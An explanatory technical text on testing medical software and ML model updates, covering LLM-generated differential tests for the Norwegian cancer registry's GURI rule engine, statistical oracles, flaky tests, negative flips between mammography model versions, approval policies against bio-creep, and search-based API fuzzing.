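The Norwegian registry's testers used a differential test on GURI, the rule engine. *LLMs in the Heart of Differential Testing* (Isaku, Laaber and colleagues, 2024) describes their method, LLMeDiff. It uses a language model only to read a medical rule and write test inputs for it. A program then runs each input through GURI and through a simpler reference version, Dvare++.

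One of the rules is:

surgery = 97 and basis = 70, 75 or 76 ⟹ topography = 619 and messageType = H

Topography is the site of the tumour, and 619 stands for the prostate. The prompt asks for one input for each of the three main results. For the Fail case, the model should change only a value on the right-hand side. Suitable answers would be:

| Intended result | Surgery | Basis | Topography | Message type |
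|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 97 | 70 | 619 | H |
| Fail | 97 | 70 | 509 | H |
| Not Applied | 96 | 60 | 509 | H |

GURI needs a complete cancer message, so LLMeDiff fills in the other variables with fixed values that cause no errors. If GURI and Dvare++ return different results, LLMeDiff reports a mismatch to the developers.

The experiment used 58 real rules and four language models. Each model was asked for tests 30 times per rule. (The paper starts with 70 validation rules and leaves out 22 complex ones, which gives 48, so the 58 probably include separate versions of the same rule.) GPT-3.5 returned a complete set of tests in the right format 97% of the time, Llama 2 92%, Mixtral 64% and Mistral 61%. The models often produced inputs that did not have the intended result, but these can still be useful because the two engines should agree on any input. Mistral's tests led to the most mismatches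 between the engines (44, compared with 32 for GPT-3.5). These totals count some rules more than once.

Isaku and colleagues examined the mismatches by hand and found inconsistencies in 22 rules:

| What GURI did | Rules |
|---|---|
| Returned an empty response when the certainty of the diagnosis was missing or invalid | 11 |
| Never returned Pass for an older version of a rule | 5 |
| Always returned Not Applied | 3 |
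| Returned a server error for an invalid date or an unexpected date format | 2 |
| Returned Warning instead of Fail | 1 |

Some of this behaviour may be intentional. The registry may have switched off an old version of a rule, and it may be correct for GURI to reject a date in the wrong format, though a clear message would be more useful than a server error. A developer has to find the cause of each mismatch. Isaku and colleagues do not report how many were real faults, so the share of rules with mismatches, 22 out of 58, cannot be taken as a failure rate.

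The comparison also misses a large class of faults, because GURI and Dvare++ both use the same program, Dvare, to evaluate the rules. Sharing Dvare made the reference version easy to build and maintain. But if Dvare treated "greater than" as "greater than or equal to", both engines would return Pass for a type H message with surgery code 96 and basis 32, which should fail the rule that requires a basis above 32. They would also agree if a medical expert had typed the wrong number into the rule. LLMeDiff can only find faults in what GURI adds around Dvare, and the inconsistencies in the table all seem to be of that kind.

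The language models also missed a simple fault. GURI accepts a plain number such as 7 as a date, while Dvare++ returns an error. A single test with such a number would have revealed the difference, but the models always wrote properly formatted dates. Isaku and colleagues expect that EvoMaster, a tool that searches for test inputs automatically, would have generated one.

### Newer language models as testers

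The four language models in that experiment are now outdated, and current ones would probably make far fewer formatting errors. Researchers have since begun having models write the expected results as well as the inputs. *SATORI* (2025) does this for web services without needing to run the service first. GURI is also a web service. *SATORI* was evaluated on 17 operations from 12 industrial services.

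A better model does not solve the oracle problem if it has only the program's code to learn from. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three scientific software projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests had missed. A language model then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

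Test-writing tools contribute to this because they usually revise or discard a test that fails on the current code, even though that test may have found a fault. A test that treats faulty behaviour as correct also causes trouble later, because it fails when a developer repairs the code. Charoosaei and colleagues found that 83% to 91% of these tests still enforced their fault after several later changes to the software. LLMeDiff avoids part of the problem because its tests come from the medical rules, which are separate from GURI's code.

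It is also hard to tell whether a generated oracle is any good. Researchers often compare it with one that a person wrote, but *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) warns that a match does not prove the oracle correct. A more direct check is to plant faults and count how many the tests catch. Laaber and colleagues prepared 2,279 altered rules for this purpose, for example by changing a date or swapping "and" with "or".

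### A bound on the failure rate

No useful medical model is right about every patient, so one wrong answer should not always fail the whole test. A *statistical oracle* passes a system if the evidence shows that its failure rate is below a chosen bound.

Suppose a registry sends 299 randomly chosen reports through its coding system and experts confirm every code. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%, this is

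0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A system that fails on 1% of reports or more would therefore pass all 299 tests less than 5% of the time. This makes 1% an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, the bound after n tests without a failure is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If one of the tests fails, the registry needs 473 tests to reach the same bound. Even a 1% failure rate would mean about 3,000 wrong codes a year in the Norwegian registry's pathology reports. The same calculation helps set sample sizes for checks after release.

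The calculation breaks down when tests tend to fail together. Suppose the 299 reports come from 23 hospitals, with 13 from each, and each hospital has its own template. If a template either always works or always fails, the registry has really run only 23 tests, and the bound rises from 1% to about 12%. Most cases lie somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between results from the same hospital and m the number of reports from each, the effective number of tests is roughly

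n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the 299 reports are equivalent to about 136 independent ones, and the bound is 2.2%. Software test failures often share causes too. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of the intermittently failing tests it studied failed in clusters, which averaged 13.5 tests each.

The bound also applies only to data like those in the test. Suppose a coding model fails on 10% of reports that use a new template and on no others. If 1% of the stored reports use the template, the failure rate on stored reports is 0.1%, and a random sample of 299 has a 74% chance of producing no failures. If 20% of live reports use the template, the live failure rate is 2%, twice the upper bound inferred from the test. Zhang and colleagues observe that stored test data usually do not fully represent future data, which is one reason they consider tests after release essential.

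Even with perfect sampling, a statistical oracle does not distinguish between harmless and dangerous failures. A system could fail less than 1% of the time and still miscode every case of a rare cancer. A statistical oracle also needs another oracle to decide whether each output is wrong. If a tester runs 299 metamorphic tests without a violation, the result bounds the rate of violations, but the rate of wrong answers could be much higher.

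### Tests that fail without any change

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the software. *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues) examined 75 reports and fixes of flaky tests in 20 projects. In 45 of them, the cause was randomness in the algorithm, for example in training. Developers most often responded by adjusting the threshold for passing.

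Setting the pass limit too low can hide a real fault. Suppose a hospital retrains a sepsis model from a new random starting point each time it runs a test. The model's sensitivity averages 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A test that requires at least 0.90 fails about half the time even when nothing is wrong, so the team lowers the limit to 0.80. Later, a faulty interface drops the lactate values and sensitivity falls to 0.84. The test still passes, although the model now misses 160 of every 1,000 patients with sepsis instead of 100. A limit of 0.87 would have caught nearly every such failure. If the results follow a normal distribution, it would also have raised a false alarm only about once in 700 runs.

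In *FASER*, Xia, Dutta and colleagues examined tolerances of this kind in 87 tests from 22 machine-learning projects and found that 23 were too loose. One test required a measured value to stay below 0.5. Changing a minus sign to a plus in the code made the results worse, but the value stayed below 0.5, so the test still passed. The researchers' method runs the correct code and versions with planted faults many times each, then chooses the limit that best separates the two sets of results. For this test it suggested 0.29, which the correct code would still meet more than 99% of the time.

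Developers can also make a test repeatable by fixing the *random seed*, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. This stops the flakiness, but Xia and colleagues warn that it may hide faults that appear only with other random values. Running the test with several fixed seeds would reduce that risk.

Tests can also be flaky for reasons other than random numbers. For example, one test may leave a cancer message in the database, so that the next test finds an existing case where it expects none. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends restoring the program and its environment to exactly the same state before each test. Reading a test's code is often not enough to identify such problems. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) reports that two published flaky-test detectors did no better than guessing the same answer every time on projects they had not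 been trained on.

*230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) points out that flaky tests can also detect real defects, so ignoring a test because it is known to be flaky can mean missing one. Rerunning a failed test is also risky when the model's output is random. Suppose a language model gives the right code for a report in nine runs out of ten. If the tester allows three attempts and accepts any success, the test passes 99.9% of the time, even though the model will get one report in ten wrong in live use, where it has only one attempt at each.

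## Comparing a new model version with the old one

A retrained model usually corrects some of the old version's errors and makes some new ones. A *negative flip* is a single case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the opposite. To count flips, a tester runs both versions on the same inputs, with the rest of the software unchanged, and compares their answers case by case. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the *negative flip rate* as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong:

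negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

A change in accuracy does not reveal this rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel out:

new accuracy − old accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of cases

Suppose a coding model gets 900 of 1,000 pathology reports right and its successor gets 920 right. The new version may have corrected 20 errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 100 and made 80 new ones. The negative flip rate is 0% in the first case and 8.9% in the second (80 of the 900 reports the old version got right). The rate can't be higher than 8.9%, because the new version makes only 80 errors in total.

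### Two versions of a mammography program

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial program, on 117,709 stored examinations from two breast centres in central Norway. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. The data include 737 cancers found by screening and 200 *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening round that had not found them.

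The newer version ranked the examinations better. Its AUC for screen-detected cancers was 0.976 (95% confidence interval 0.970 to 0.981), up from 0.949 (0.939 to 0.959). With interval cancers included, the AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. If a score of 10 counts as the right answer for a woman with cancer, the individual results were:

| | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 from both versions | 631 | 66 |
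| Moved up to 10 | 58 | 23 |
| Moved down from 10 | 11 | 24 |
| Below 10 with both versions | 37 | 87 |
| Total with a score of 10, old version | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 90 of 200 (45.0%) |
| Total with a score of 10, new version | 689 of 737 (93.5%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Negative flip rate | 11 of 642 (1.7%) | 24 of 90 (26.7%) |

The update moved 47 of the 200 interval cancers into or out of the top score, although the totals barely changed. More than a quarter of the cancers flagged by the old version were not flagged by the new one.

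The flips also differed in tumour grade. Among the 58 screen-detected cancers that moved up, 9 of the 45 invasive tumours with a known grade were grade 3, the most aggressive. Among the 11 that moved down, 6 of the 10 invasive tumours with a known grade were grade 3. Ten tumours are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is a good reason to examine individual flips as well as count them.

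The effect of a changed score on a woman's care depends on how the clinic uses the score. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that used version 1.7, two radiologists read each examination with a score of 10 and one radiologist read each of the others. If a woman's score fell from 10 to 9 there, one radiologist would read her examination instead of two. Both Norwegian radiologists had rated 3 of the 11 downgraded cancers as at least moderately suspicious, so a single reader would probably have caught those three.

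For a woman without cancer, a negative flip is a move up to a score of 10. Larsen and colleagues report individual moves only for cancers, but their totals limit how many negative flips there could have been among healthy women. The number of cancer-free examinations with a score of 10 rose from 11,231 to 11,827, so there were at least 596 negative flips. There could have been as many as 11,827 if the two versions had flagged entirely different women. The negative flip rate for healthy women is therefore between 0.6% and 11.2%. The newer version also gave a 10 to more of the 3,071 examinations that had led to a false alarm in ordinary screening (963, compared with 774), so it would have supported the radiologists' mistakes more often.

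### Is a lower score for an interval cancer an error?

Radiologists missed some interval cancers that were visible on the earlier mammogram. Others were too small to see or had not yet begun to grow. According to earlier reviews cited by Larsen and colleagues, about 20% to 30% of interval cancers are missed ones, which would be 40 to 60 of these 200. The old version gave 90 of the 200 a score of 10. If the estimate holds here, at least 30 of those 90 mammograms showed nothing that a radiologist would call a missed cancer even in hindsight. When the new version lowers the score of such an image, the lower score may be more accurate.

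On the other hand, a high score can be useful even when no tumour is visible. About 10% of all examinations get a 10, so by chance about 20 of the 200 interval cancers would get that score. Both versions gave it to more than four times as many, and some of the excess may come from faint signs that people overlook. If women with no visible tumour dropped below 10, a clinic that used the score to offer extra scans would lose something, but one that used it to direct radiologists to suspicious spots would not. The study did not check where the program had marked the images, so some of the top scores may have been based on harmless tissue.

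A tester therefore has to choose the test oracle before counting flips. All 24 downgraded interval cancers are errors if the oracle is "cancer within two years", but perhaps only a few are if it is "cancer visible on this image". To apply the second standard, radiologists would have to re-read the 47 changed mammograms knowing the later diagnosis, but preferably not knowing which version had flagged each one.

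### Users who have learned the old version's habits

A more accurate model can temporarily make a doctor less accurate. Suppose a model assesses 800 ordinary patients and 200 with kidney failure. The old version is correct for 95% of the ordinary patients but only 60% of those with kidney failure. An experienced doctor has learned this, so she follows the model for ordinary patients and uses her own judgement for patients with kidney failure, where she is correct 90% of the time. The new version is correct for 94% of the ordinary patients and 98% of those with kidney failure, which raises the model's overall accuracy from 88% to 94.8%. But until the doctor learns that the model has improved for kidney failure, she will keep using her own judgement for those patients, and her overall accuracy will fall from 94% to 93.2%.

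| | Right decisions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Old model alone | 880 |
| Doctor with the old model | 940 |
| New model alone | 948 |
| Doctor with the new model and her old habits | 932 |

The new model is correct for 68 more patients per 1,000 than the old one, but the doctor's decisions have become slightly worse because she follows the model where it has declined and ignores it where it has improved. Once she learns to trust it for kidney failure as well, she decides correctly for 948 patients per 1,000.

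Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a way to estimate this kind of disruption without questioning users. An older measure, *backwards trust compatibility*, is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right, or one minus the negative flip rate. It depends on the decision thresholds, and many clinicians use risk scores to rank patients without any fixed threshold. *Rank-based compatibility* works with pairs instead. Each pair has one patient i who did not have the outcome, such as death in hospital, and one patient j who did. A model ranks the pair correctly if j gets the higher risk. With p for the old model's risks and p′ for the new model's, the measure is

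C = Σ 1(p_i < p_j) × 1(p′_i < p′_j) / Σ 1(p_i < p_j)

where both sums run over all pairs and 1(…) is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of the pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. In the researchers' illustration, the old model ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new one 28. The new model keeps 25 of the original 26, so C is 25/26, or about 0.96.

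The two AUCs already set a minimum for C. The new model ranks a share 1 − AUC_new of all pairs wrongly, and in the worst case the old model had ranked all of those correctly. This gives

C ≥ (AUC_old + AUC_new − 1) / AUC_old

For the two Transpara versions and screen-detected cancers, the minimum is (0.949 + 0.976 − 1) / 0.949, or about 0.975. C is an average over millions of pairs, so a high value can hide changes that matter for individual patients. A cancer whose score falls from 10 to 9 still ranks above most healthy women and barely affects C, but in the Swedish trial one reader instead of two would have examined the mammogram. Rank-based compatibility suits wards that rank patients by risk. Where a threshold triggers an action, the tester also needs to count the negative flips at that threshold.

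Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for each pair that the old model ranked correctly and the new one does not. On stored intensive-care records, this raised C by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) compared with ordinary ways of selecting an update, without a significant loss of AUC. The gain is small, and only a study with clinicians could show whether it improves decisions. A list of the patient groups in which the new version behaves differently might help users just as much.

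### A series of small declines

Regulators and hospitals often ask only that a new version be "not worse" than the old one, within some margin. If each of five updates lowers sensitivity by 1.5 percentage points, each passes a margin of 2 points, but together they lower it by 7.5. This is called *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to match the previous one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) show in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that a model can get worse over successive updates even when each update has to improve at least one performance measure. Their standard accepts a new version if no measure falls by more than a margin ε and at least one rises. With ε = 5 points, one update may lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25. The next may raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower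 specificity by 2.5. After both updates, each measure is 1.25 points lower, and after 20 updates that alternate in this way, each is 12.5 points lower.

The researchers simulated several approval policies in two situations, running each situation 50 times. In the first, the proposed versions got steadily worse through such trade-offs. In the second, they improved for a while and then alternated between decline and improvement.

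| Policy | A new version has to pass against | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (no updates) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved version, with more tolerance for error after clear improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

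Comparing proposals only with the latest version allowed bio-creep, while comparing them only with the first version prevented it. But once the model had improved, the second policy accepted proposals that were much worse than the latest version because they still beat the first. BAC and BABR avoided both problems.

BAC, short for "bad approval count", keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. A bad approval is one that falls short of any earlier approved version. Each new comparison uses up part of this error budget, which becomes available again when the comparison leaves the window. BAC also delays good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the approved version, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole run with BAC, 77.1% with Reset and 79.0% when every update went straight into use. Feng and colleagues conclude that BAC and BABR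 cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

These guarantees assume that patients and data stay the same. In a simulation where a version could be better at one time and worse at another, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model without updates. Performance rose and fell repeatedly, so the final values exaggerate the harm. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 68.7% with BAC and 71.2% with the original model, so the approval policy still did harm.

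Feng (2020) addresses this weakness in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* with a method that learns how cautious to be when approving updates. It starts with many approval strategies, from very strict to very lenient, and gives more weight to those that would have worked well on recent data. It can also withhold a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss of δ. The average loss then stays below δ plus a small margin if the data change by no more than a known amount from one step to the next. The method also needs correct labels for a random sample of current patients at every step. Hospitals can seldom guarantee either limited change or prompt labels. The switch to new X-ray software in Scotland changed the data abruptly, and screening labels may take two years to arrive.

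### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers usually test many candidate versions with different settings on a validation set, keep the best one and often report its score as evidence of improvement. Suppose 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the old model, and random error in each measured difference has a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring candidate will appear about 1.9 points better than the old model on average.

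Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes an acceptance rule for this situation. With the standard settings, it works as follows:

1. Train the basic models on 630 labelled records and keep another 1,800 for choosing and judging the update.
2. Divide the 1,800 into three groups. Choose the best candidate on two of them and compare it with the old model on the third. Repeat this until each group has served once as the judge, then combine the results. This is *cross-fitting*.
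3. Draw 20,000 random samples from the combined results, each as large as the original, and recalculate the gain every time. This is the *bootstrap*.
4. Accept the update only if the 5th percentile of these gains is above a margin of 0.005.
5. After acceptance, choose the final version again using all 1,800 records.

The final version may differ from the candidates used in the comparison, so the 5th percentile does not guarantee how it will perform. Sunaryono therefore checked each accepted update on separate records and called it a *false improvement* if it did no better than the old model on those records.

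Twelve of the test tasks were clinical and used stored data, for example to predict death in intensive care or to identify people with kidney disease from survey answers. The main measure was *net benefit*:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p expresses how serious a missed case is compared with a false alarm. With p = 0.2, one true positive is worth four false positives. In 2,400 trials, a naive rule that accepted every measured gain approved about 2,270 updates, of which 453 (20.0%) were false improvements. BRIDGE approved 1,199 updates, none of which was a false improvement, but it approved about a fifth fewer worthwhile updates than the naive rule.

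The fall in false improvements from 20.0% to 0% depends heavily on the data and the measure. All 453 false improvements came from two US health surveys, and the reduction was not statistically significant across the six data sources (p = 0.17). The run was also a second attempt, because an earlier one with a different main measure had failed one of the study's own criteria. When the measure was the average of sensitivity and specificity, only 0.3% of the naive rule's approvals were false improvements, which left very few to prevent.

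Cross-fitting, the most elaborate part of the method, may also matter less than the rest. In the clinical tasks, the bootstrap and the margin together let through no false improvements even without cross-fitting. A hospital could get most of the benefit by rejecting updates whose gain is small or uncertain.

An update can improve a model overall and still cause many negative flips. Per 1,000 patients, the updates that BRIDGE accepted added about 91 true positives and 197 false positives, raising the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386. They therefore caused at least 197 negative flips among people without the condition. Part of the gain came from lowering the threshold from 0.5, which did not suit the chosen measure. A hospital that could not handle four times as many referrals would have to reject these updates, whatever their net benefit.

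BRIDGE also assumes that the labelled records resemble the patients the new version will assess, so it does not protect against drift, a distribution shift that develops while the model is in use.

### Using the same test set again

Repeated use of one test set creates the same bias more slowly. Suppose a team tests 20 new versions over several years, none better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers can also add to the bias unintentionally. If they adjust the model until it gets the failed cases right, its score on that test set rises even if the model is no better for other patients.

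Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each proposal only on data collected after the developers proposed it. New data also contain the latest report templates and equipment settings. For rare cancers, where new cases arrive too slowly, a hospital can divide its stored cases instead. Developers can use one part freely, for example to check that an old fault has not returned, while someone else withholds the other part from them for use in release decisions. The withheld part also becomes less reliable with reuse, since each decision reveals a little about it. BRIDGE limits the bias within a single decision but doesn't yet bound the errors over a series of updates.

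### Labelling only the disagreements

Checking a new version on recent data is expensive because experts have to label the cases. But if both versions give the same answer, the label can't affect the comparison, since they are either both right or both wrong. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns this into a test procedure. Let Δ be the average loss of the new model minus that of the old one, ρ the share of cases on which they disagree, and B the largest possible loss on one case. Cases of agreement contribute nothing to Δ, and each disagreement contributes at most B in either direction, so

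|Δ| ≤ B × ρ

If two versions of a registry's coding model disagree on 0.4% of reports, their accuracies can differ by at most 0.4 percentage points, whatever the right codes are. A registry that tolerates a decline of 1 point could therefore accept the new version without labelling any reports. Because the disagreement rate is an estimate, the procedure uses the upper end of a confidence interval that remains valid however often the tester checks the results.

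If the versions disagree more often, experts label a random sample of the disagreements. Suppose the versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 reports, and coders check each of those 300 with a probability of one half. Of 150 checked reports, only the new version is right on 45, only the old version is right on 30, and both are wrong on 75. Each checked report stands for two, so the estimated change in the error rate is 2 × (30 − 45) / 10,000, a fall of 0.3 percentage points. Sampling from all reports instead would take about 1/ρ times as many labels for the same certainty, where ρ is the share of reports on which the versions disagree. In this example, that is about 33 times as many.

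Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models for text, documents and images, none of them from health care. With a tolerance of 1 point, the method approved the new version without any labels in 56% of the tests of acceptable updates. Where the two versions disagreed more often, approval took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the tester labelled every case. The method raised an alarm in 651 of 660 tests in which the new version was at least 2 points worse, and never when it was no worse. Most of the harmless updates changed very few answers, whereas the two Transpara versions gave different verdicts on 116 of 937 cancers (12.4%), so the method would probably save a clinic less labelling.

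The method is valid under these conditions:

- The loss depends only on the answer and the truth, not on the model's score. (There is an extension for losses that change smoothly with the score.)
- The decision to label a case must not depend on whether the answer was wrong. A hospital that labels cases after complaints breaks this rule.
- Both versions have to run on the same current cases, which must come from a stable population.

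When a disease is rare, a low disagreement rate can hide serious errors. Only 0.8% of the Norwegian examinations had a cancer diagnosis within two years. A new version that agreed with the old one on every healthy woman but missed every cancer would disagree on at most 0.8% of examinations, and could pass a tolerance of 1 point without any labels. Giving a missed cancer a higher loss than a false alarm addresses this. If the loss is 100 times as high, B is 100, and approval without labels requires disagreement on fewer than one examination in 10,000. Few updates would qualify, so for most, radiologists would have to look at the disagreements.

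Under drift, Δ has no single value to estimate. In Balachandran's tests, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true running average in 6.4% of runs when the data changed gradually and in 15.9% when changes came in sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases lowered the miss rates to 0.01% and 6.5% of the 2,000-case periods, respectively. However, these periods contain fewer cases than full runs, so small declines are harder to detect.

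For a series of updates, the method uses new data each time and divides one error budget among all the tests. This protects only against wrong verdicts, although Balachandran presents it as protection against bio-creep. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points would all correctly pass a tolerance of 1 point, and accuracy would fall by 9 points. To prevent that, a hospital would also have to compare each new version with the earlier approved ones, as in the BAC policy. It could keep the first version running in the background for this purpose.

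### Predicting flips in language models

If a hospital could predict which cases were likely to flip, it could send them to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested such prediction on five updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming tasks. They compared the new model's confidence with several measures of how much the update had changed the model's behaviour on a given input.

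No measure predicted negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) well on every task. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted them with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly, and in live use nobody knows which questions those are. On all the questions together, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. On programming tasks, changes in the probability that the two versions gave to the same text often added information. The old model's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on the multiple-choice questions but little better than chance on programming tasks, so negative flips were not simply the old model's difficult cases.

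The researchers then sent the 10% of cases with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. This helps only if the switch corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They chose the measure after seeing the results, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain.

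These models are small by current standards, and none of the tasks was medical. Selecting a diagnosis code from a fixed list resembles the multiple-choice setting, where confidence worked best. Many of the other measures require the model's internal probabilities, which commercial suppliers often do not provide. For a registry, it would be simpler to run both versions for a while and send every disagreement to a coder. This would catch every negative flip, but the old version would have to be kept running.

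### When a flip is an acceptable price

A rule against all negative flips would block almost every update. In the Norwegian data, 81 cancers gained the top score under the new version and 35 others lost it, so the rule would have blocked that update. No woman knows before screening which group she would be in, so if a top score helped equally in every case, the new version would give each woman a better chance. This is a strong argument for accepting some negative flips, but the benefit of a top score often differs between cases.

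Screening found the 737 screen-detected cancers without Transpara. The new version gave 47 more of them the top score, which helps a clinic that wants the program to replace one of its two radiologists. If a clinic keeps both radiologists and wants the program to find cancers they miss, the interval cancers are the relevant group. Among these, the update gained 23 top scores and lost 24, so it offers such a clinic no clear benefit to offset the 596 additional top scores it gave to healthy examinations.

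Flips are also harder to accept when they are concentrated in one group. If all 35 downgraded cancers came from women with dense breasts, those women would be harmed by an update that improved results for everyone else. If an overnight update silences a ward's alarm, a patient may be worse off than if there had never been an alarm, because the nurses have come to rely on it.

Clinics can flag more cancers by combining the two versions and flagging an examination if either one gives it a 10. This rule would have flagged 700 of the 737 screen-detected cancers (95.0%) and 113 of the 200 interval cancers (56.5%), more than either version alone. It would also have flagged some examinations without cancer, but the published totals only narrow their number to between 11,827 and 23,058, so a clinic would have to count them before choosing this option.

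The hospital should set its limits on negative flips before it sees the results. It might allow none on a list of large, clearly visible tumours, set a maximum rate for everything else, and have a radiologist review every cancer that loses its flag. That review is feasible with 35 such cases among 117,709 examinations.

A cancer registry can accept more changed classifications than a clinic can, provided that the changes cancel out and are not concentrated in one laboratory's reports. Unlike a clinic, it can also remedy the changes by running the new version on reports from earlier years, so that the whole series comes from the same model.

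## Testing the assembled system before release

A tester can compare two versions of a model on stored cases without running the rest of the system. Before a release, someone also has to run the whole system and send it data through its real interfaces. Researchers have tried this at the Norwegian cancer registry on GURI, the rule engine that checks cancer messages. GURI is deterministic (the same message and rules always give the same result) and contains no learned model. The experiments therefore do not test an ML-based decision component, but some of their methods would also work on a system that contains one.

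### How a search tool writes its requests

GURI is a web service that receives cancer messages from other programs and returns a status code and the result of every rule. Code 200 means the request succeeded, and code 500 means the server failed. A machine-readable *interface description* lists the addresses that accept requests and the fields that each request can contain.

EvoMaster is an open-source tool that turns such a description into tests. As *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) explains, it can work with or without the service's source code. Without it, in *black-box*, mode, the tool works roughly as follows:

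1. It picks an address and fills the fields with random values that the description allows.
2. It sends the request to the running service and reads the reply.
3. It compares the reply with a list of targets. A target is a combination of an address and a status code, such as "validation, 200".
4. If the request has reached a new target, the tool saves it in an archive.
5. When the time is up, it writes the archive out as a set of tests.

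In *white-box* mode, EvoMaster also measures what happens inside the program to steer the search. One measure is the *branch distance*, which *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (2025) defines for each kind of comparison. For the condition a < b, it is 0 if the condition is true and (a − b) + K otherwise, where K is a constant. Suppose a program treats patients under 18 differently, and K is 1. A request with age 40 has a distance of 23, one with age 25 has a distance of 8, and one with age 17 reaches the branch for patients under 18. An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps the most promising requests, changes them slightly and tries again. The tester has to write a small program that tells EvoMaster how to start, reset and stop the service, according to *Generating REST API Tests With Descriptive Names* (2025).

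This steering helps less at the registry, because GURI stores its medical rules as database entries rather than as branches in its code. A message that satisfies a rule may therefore run the same lines of code as one that breaks it. To address this, Laaber and colleagues built EvoGURI, which adds medical targets to the black-box mode. GURI applies all its rules to every message, so a single reply contains dozens of results. EvoGURI treats each result as a pair, such as "rule V01, Pass", and saves the request if any pair is new. The aim is a set of tests in which every rule returns every result it can.

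One rule requires type H messages with surgery code 96 to have a basis above 32. For this rule, EvoGURI has to find, by chance, a message that passes, one that fails and one to which the rule does not apply. If there were 5 message types and 50 surgery codes, all equally likely, one random message in 250 would be type H with code 96. A rule with several more conditions might never apply during an hour of testing.

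### Ten versions of the registry's rules

Laaber and colleagues tested five tools on ten versions of the rule set, which grew from 62 rules in December 2017 to 113 in January 2022. The tools were EvoGURI, EvoMaster in black-box mode, and EvoMaster in white-box mode with three search algorithms (MIO, MOSA and WTS). Each tool ran for one hour on each version. The researchers repeated every run 30 times because the search is partly random. They used a standalone copy of GURI, not the registry's live system.

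The tools scored almost the same on the usual measures of test quality. Each ran about 20% to 21% of the lines of code. This figure was low because only 2 of GURI's 32 addresses handle the rules. The tools also found few errors in the program, and the most common was a failure to read a malformed date.

The researchers then used their 2,279 altered rules for *mutation testing*. Each rule had one planted fault, such as a date moved by a day. The *mutation score* is the share of these faults that make at least one test fail. The table shows the scores for the latest version alongside the average number of validation rules that returned Pass or Fail during the search. Versions had an average of 54.1 validation rules.

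| Tool | Rules with a Pass | Rules with a Fail | Tests kept | Mutation score, validation | Mutation score, aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoGURI | 31.4 | 37.9 | 43 | 0.96 | 1 |
| EvoMaster, black-box | 31.4 | 38.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| EvoMaster, WTS | 22.8 | 30.9 | 50 | 0.96 | 1 |
| EvoMaster, MOSA | 16.5 | 26.2 | 48 | 0.96 | 1 |
| EvoMaster, MIO | 11.2 | 18.0 | 34 | 0.13 | 1 |

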